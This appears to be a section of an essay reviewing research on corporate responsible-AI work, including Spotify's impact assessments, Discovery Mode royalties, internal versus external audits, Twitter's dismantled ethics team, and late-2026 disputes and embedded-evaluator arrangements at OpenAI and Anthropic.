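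Later research gives more reason to worry about relying on the business case. Deng and colleagues found that many practitioners use long-term profit and reputation to persuade leaders, but people in many studies expected such arguments to produce superficial compliance. Leaders often pushed back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Customer demand can help, and so can regulation, since a company has to obey a law even when that is unprofitable. But a law helps only with the harms it covers, and few laws deal with issues such as how often a playlist features new artists.

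### What has changed since 2019

Most visibly, fewer people now seem to do this work as a hobby. Deng and colleagues found that studies from 2023 onwards describe dedicated jobs, such as responsible-AI engineers, designers and policy analysts. In some companies, good documentation now counts towards employees' key performance indicators, which is close to what the 2019 interviewees hoped for.

Some of this change could come from researchers interviewing different kinds of people. One study in the review partly avoids that problem because Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue. This is good evidence that attitudes changed, but weaker evidence of a change in what companies build.

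Companies' priorities have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. The count covers studies from 2019 onwards, including the one by Rakova, Yang, Cramer and Chowdhury, so it can't show a trend by itself, but papers from 2024 and 2025 still report the problem. Practitioners describe small teams, burnout and deadlines that leave time only for a surface-level check, and those at startups find it even harder to get support.

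Ruster is more pessimistic and writes that "little has changed" since 2020. That remark is about whether ethics guidelines have improved how organisations develop AI, a narrower question than whether companies have hired people or set up processes. Ruster also conducted no new interviews and relies heavily on the 2021 study for the sections on incentives and organisational structure. The agreement between the two papers is therefore weak evidence that the situation is still as it was in 2019.

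*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, used regressions to test how leadership commitment, principles, policies and incentives were related to particular responsible-AI practices. Managers with committed leaders had odds of following a practice that were 1.94 to 4.42 times as high as those of managers with none of these conditions, depending on the practice. If half of the managers with none of the conditions followed a practice, these ratios would mean that 66% to 82% of managers with committed leaders did. For responsible-AI principles, the ratios ranged from 1.83 for data privacy to 7.06 for training.

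Leadership commitment, principles and policies were each associated with every practice in the study. Incentives are not on that list, but the authors concluded from their interviews and regressions together that without incentives, individual product managers can adopt only some of the practices. The result for principles need not contradict Cramer's complaint that principles are not enough, because a company that publishes principles may already have been paying for training, and a regression of this kind can't establish which came first.

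## The case against relying on in-house work, and the replies

Cramer and the critics of in-house work agree on many of the facts, including that staff lack time, good measures and authority. They disagree about whether a company can fix these problems from the inside or whether the work mainly helps it carry on as before.

### Criticism that a company can absorb

In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) studied the people responsible for ethics at large technology companies, whom they call "ethics owners". They interviewed 17 people, all at companies with more than 1,000 employees, and drew on their own fieldwork. Nearly all the interviewees said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. But Metcalf, Moss and boyd doubted that the jobs could do much about the causes of that pressure, because ethics owners had to work within the assumptions that the industry's critics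 were attacking.

They identified three such assumptions: that talented engineers are the best judges of what their products do, that social problems have technical solutions, and that the market rewards the best solution. An ethics checklist fits the first two well, because it leaves engineers to decide what counts as harm, and completing it can make the ethical work seem finished. On the third, a research leader told the interviewers that any process had to add value, or employees would skip it as a pointless roadblock "because they don't have to". Another interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot, which implies that a harm matters when it might cost the company money.

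Careful procedures can even make a company more comfortable with danger. Metcalf, Moss and boyd cite Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster, which found that NASA's engineers and managers gradually came to accept evidence that something was wrong while following their own risk procedures. NASA at least knew which outcomes were intolerable, such as the loss of a crew. Technology companies have no such agreed limit, and the Spotify teams that asked for acceptable thresholds faced the same problem on a smaller scale.

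This objection differs from the charge of ethics washing, which means using the appearance of ethical work to protect a reputation or avoid regulation without changing conduct. One engineer did tell the interviewers that sometimes "the appearance of effort matters more than results". But Metcalf, Moss and boyd saw no reason to doubt that ethics owners meant well. They worried that sincere people could end up with much the same result, so an ethics team's good intentions don't answer the objection. They also wrote that it was too early to know whether the new teams would change anything.

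Rakova, Yang, Cramer and Chowdhury cite *Owning Ethics* on the divided position of these employees but do not dispute its conclusion, so any reply is a reconstruction from the rest of their paper. They borrow the idea of "tempered radicals", employees who change a company through small, persistent steps and present their work in terms that appeal to its interests. Such employees use the language of business as a tactic, as in the quality argument for fixing voice search. A few interviewees also said that their companies had moved beyond ethics washing.

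A successful tactic and an absorbed criticism look the same as long as the company's interests coincide with the public's. Telling them apart requires a case where an ethics team persuaded its company to give up something it wanted. Spotify's published results include few such cases. The closest is a reduction in data use, which Ashar and colleagues say went beyond privacy compliance, although its stated purpose was to improve the product. There may be better examples that outsiders haven't heard of, since companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, as Metcalf, Moss and boyd themselves point out.

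### Measuring something other than the harm

Metcalf, Moss and three other researchers developed a more specific criticism in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021). They distinguish harms, which people experience, from "impacts", the measures that assessors use in their place. An environmental assessment, for example, measures pollutants in a river, although the harm is that people fall ill. Connecting the two takes a chemist, a doctor and perhaps a child psychologist. If nobody makes the connection, a company can improve the measurement without reducing the harm.

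The main example Metcalf and colleagues give is a 2018 human rights assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar by the consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility. The consultants followed the standard list of human rights. Under the right to security, they recorded that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that incited violence. But the assessment could be correct in every category and still leave out the reason it was requested. According to Metcalf and colleagues, it did not mention the refugee crisis that Facebook was accused of worsening, in which 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh.

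Music has an equivalent gap between impact and harm, though the harm is less severe. A 5% drop in recommendations is an impact, and it becomes a harm if it leaves a musician unable to pay the rent.

On this point, Cramer and co-authors did respond to the critics. Ashar and colleagues quote the 2021 paper's warning that assessments could become perfunctory, and present their study as the kind of research into practice that was missing. They conclude that an assessment should not be a checklist, and that it should lead to specific action and change as teams learn. Spotify's template also used open questions, whereas Canada's government used a scored questionnaire that Metcalf and colleagues criticise as shallow. Some of the Spotify teams' answers came close to describing real harms, such as fewer artists being able to make a living if a system recommended only popular ones.

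This is a fair reply to the charge of box-ticking, but it only partly closes the gap between impact and harm, because employees were imagining what might happen to artists who took no part. In a follow-up to *Owning Ethics*, Moss and Metcalf (2020) add that ethics owners have information only about their products' users. A streaming service, for example, can count the plays of the musicians on it but has much less information about musicians who gave up.

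### Discovery Mode: when the price is the complaint

Spotify announced Discovery Mode in November 2020. An artist or label chooses tracks to prioritise, and Spotify makes its algorithm more likely to play them in personalised sessions such as radio and autoplay. In return, the rights holder accepts a lower royalty on those streams, and Spotify has put the reduction at 30% in its published terms. Cramer's team is not known to have worked on Discovery Mode, so it is only a test case here for what an internal review could change.

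With a 30% reduction, a track needs about 43% more streams from these sessions to earn the same amount (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). A single artist who signs up might well get them, but if every artist signs up, the boosts cancel out. Listeners play no more music than before, and artists as a group earn 30% less from these sessions. Anyone who then withdraws loses streams to those who stay. In June 2021, Jerrold Nadler and Hank Johnson, two members of the US House Judiciary Committee, warned Spotify of such a "race to the bottom". Spotify defended the programme by saying that it required no upfront budget, which made it available to artists at any stage of their careers.

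A product review might make Discovery Mode fairer. The team could check which genres lose exposure when others pay for it, and whether small artists who sign up gain as much as famous ones. It could also limit the size of the boost, drop promoted tracks that listeners keep skipping, or tell listeners which recommendations involve a commercial arrangement.

None of them would remove the lower royalty, because that is the price of Discovery Mode, and without it the promotion would be free. Removing it is a decision for senior executives, who have a financial reason to refuse, and not for the engineers who maintain the recommender, who don't negotiate with record labels. The usual advice to present fairness as a matter of quality doesn't help either, since the complaint would remain even if the recommendations were excellent.

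One could reply on Cramer's behalf, again as a reconstruction, by citing the 2019 principle that not everything should be built and the veto that groups at Rakova and co-authors' workshop proposed. Both support the right to refuse a product like this one. But Spotify's published assessment process gave nobody that power, so on commercial terms the critics seem to be right. Their case is weaker for faults that the company has no reason to keep, such as a voice search that can't recognise a song title.

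### A company as its own judge

Even a review with more power would leave the company judging its own conduct. Metcalf and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. It requires someone to explain their conduct to a forum, a body that can question the explanation and pass a judgment that has consequences. In American environmental reviews, the developer explains the project and a government agency can demand changes. A company that assesses its own algorithms both gives the explanation and judges it.

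Over time, such a company may also come to define its own obligations. Lauren Edelman and Shauhin Talesh call this "legal endogeneity." When a law is vague, companies work out what compliance means in practice, and their version becomes the accepted one. A law that requires companies to consider algorithmic harm could end up requiring only that they tick a box to say they have. Metcalf and colleagues still think self-study is better than no study.

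The law professor Sonia Katyal saw more promise in work done inside companies. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she argued for "greater endogeneity" in protecting civil rights, through codes of conduct, impact statements and protection for whistleblowers. Her reasons were that American legislators were reluctant to act and that companies knew far more about their systems than the public did. The first reason has weakened somewhat since the EU adopted its AI Act, but the second still holds. By including whistleblowers, she also allowed that a company's own account might be incomplete.

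Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, examined how well different kinds of audit work, reviewing 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 and audits by journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultants and government bodies. They warn that internal auditors may have conflicts of interest, may face retaliation or censorship, and may have to narrow an audit until the result means little. They count any auditor under contract to the company as internal, including an outside firm. For example, HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and set the audit's scope. Critics later accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings.

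Spotify called its assessments "internal audits", but product teams answered the questions about their own systems. Birhane and colleagues require either auditors who are adequately separate from the people who built the system or an audit process distinct from the engineering. It is therefore doubtful whether Spotify's assessments were audits by their standards.

### What outsiders can do

The best-known evidence for outside pressure is Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial software that classified faces by gender. They found that the software misclassified darker-skinned women most often, and they named the companies. In a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the software. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three companies named in the first audit.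 At Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, the error rates for this group were 31.4% and 22.5%.

This comparison covers only five companies, and the ones named were not chosen at random. Amazon and Kairos also had no earlier results in the study, so they might have been improving too. Still, the comparison is better evidence than anything Spotify has published about its assessments, because Raji and Buolamwini measured the products before and after and compared them with other companies' products.

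Rakova and colleagues discussed Gender Shades three years before the paper by Birhane and co-authors, so they were replying to the general objection, not to that paper. They argued that an external audit can create momentum inside a company, while internal staff have more data and can finish an audit before a product is released. Groups at their workshop similarly thought outsiders could build coalitions and apply pressure more freely, since employees may fear the consequences of speaking up.

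The voice-search study shows the difference in access. Anyone with a phone could have tested popular songs by voice, but screening thousands of tracks required Spotify's logs, and only Spotify could add the aliases. But Springer and Cramer could not have embarrassed a reluctant company as Buolamwini and Gebru did without risking their jobs.

Birhane and colleagues come fairly close to this position. They found that an audit's goals, target, scope and communication can matter much more than whether the auditor is internal or external. External auditors struggle to get data and, like internal ones, may face retaliation. Companies can also ignore them. Among the audits Birhane and colleagues studied, those by journalists had the most impact. Reporting by ProPublica and The Markup, for example, helped lead to a settlement that required Facebook to stop using a targeting tool for housing advertisements.

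The case for having both internal and external audits is good, but a company can ignore both. The housing settlement worked because the Department of Justice could enforce it, and auditors don't have that power.

Spotify brought in outside views through its Safety Advisory Council, a group of outside experts it set up in June 2022 to advise it on safety. In one post, Spotify thanked the council for "ongoing feedback" on the impact assessments and wrote that external auditing complements its internal work, but it did not name an external audit of any system. The product teams were apparently willing to go further, since Ashar and colleagues report that the teams wanted to work with outside experts.

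The council does not meet Metcalf and colleagues' definition of a forum, because Spotify does not have to follow its advice. When Spotify announced the council, it said that members would not make enforcement decisions about particular content or creators. The company also has not published the feedback on the assessments, so outsiders can't check what it did with that feedback.

### Work that management can end

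Interviewees told Metcalf, Moss and boyd that companies tend to take up ethics work only once they feel sure they will survive, and that investors often pressure the people who want to prioritize it. If that is right, a company in financial trouble or with a new owner could easily drop the work.

In November 2022, the month after he bought Twitter, Elon Musk laid off about half its staff. The layoffs included Rumman Chowdhury, Cramer's co-author on the 2021 study, and effectively ended the machine-learning ethics team that Chowdhury led, Will Knight reported in *Wired*.

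The team had done what defenders of in-house work hope for. After users complained that Twitter's automatic photo cropping favoured white faces, the team tested the system, found a modest bias towards white people and towards women, and published the results in 2021. Twitter then largely gave up automatic cropping. Ashar and colleagues cite this audit as an example of the deeper investigation that an impact assessment might prompt. They do not discuss the loss of the team, which happened almost two years before their paper appeared.

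Cramer's co-authored work offers two possible replies, though neither was written about Twitter. One is to spread the work across product teams. If each team has a trained representative and reviews are routine, some of the work may survive the loss of a central team. This would help against ordinary staff turnover and budget cuts. It probably would not have helped much at Twitter, where the new owner cut staff across the company, and Spotify itself wrote that the work needs continual investment.

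The more promising reply relies on the law. Rakova and colleagues describe research by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan on how companies handle privacy. When privacy rules were broad and somewhat ambiguous, companies depended on the judgment of their internal specialists, which gave those specialists more power and independence. A company that must satisfy a regulator has a reason to keep the people who know how to do it. But critics of legal endogeneity worry about the same vagueness, and vague rules may protect the specialists' jobs without ensuring that they use their power well.

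More recent evidence comes from companies that develop advanced AI models, where the stakes and kinds of harm are very different from those in music streaming. This evidence concerns events in late 2026, after the papers by Cramer and her co-authors, and is not part of their argument.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides gave the Associated Press conflicting accounts (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had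 communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company may have good reasons to protect confidential information, even from an evaluator it works with. But if employees don't know what they may tell an evaluator, they are likely to share less, whatever the reason for the dismissals. That would weaken the arrangement Rakova and co-authors recommended, in which insiders supply the knowledge and outsiders apply the pressure.

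The same autumn, two leading developers gave outside evaluators unusually close access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

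These evaluators come closer than Spotify's council to having both inside knowledge and the freedom of an outsider. Their freedom will depend on how the companies use their remaining powers. A short redaction could remove the one number that shows a test went badly. A month's delay would matter little for a general study, but a great deal for a finding about a model due for release in two weeks.

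Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. However, a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change its practices. METR is a nonprofit with no such legal power, and it is inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. Different management could presumably withdraw that permission, just as Twitter's new owner cut Chowdhury's team.
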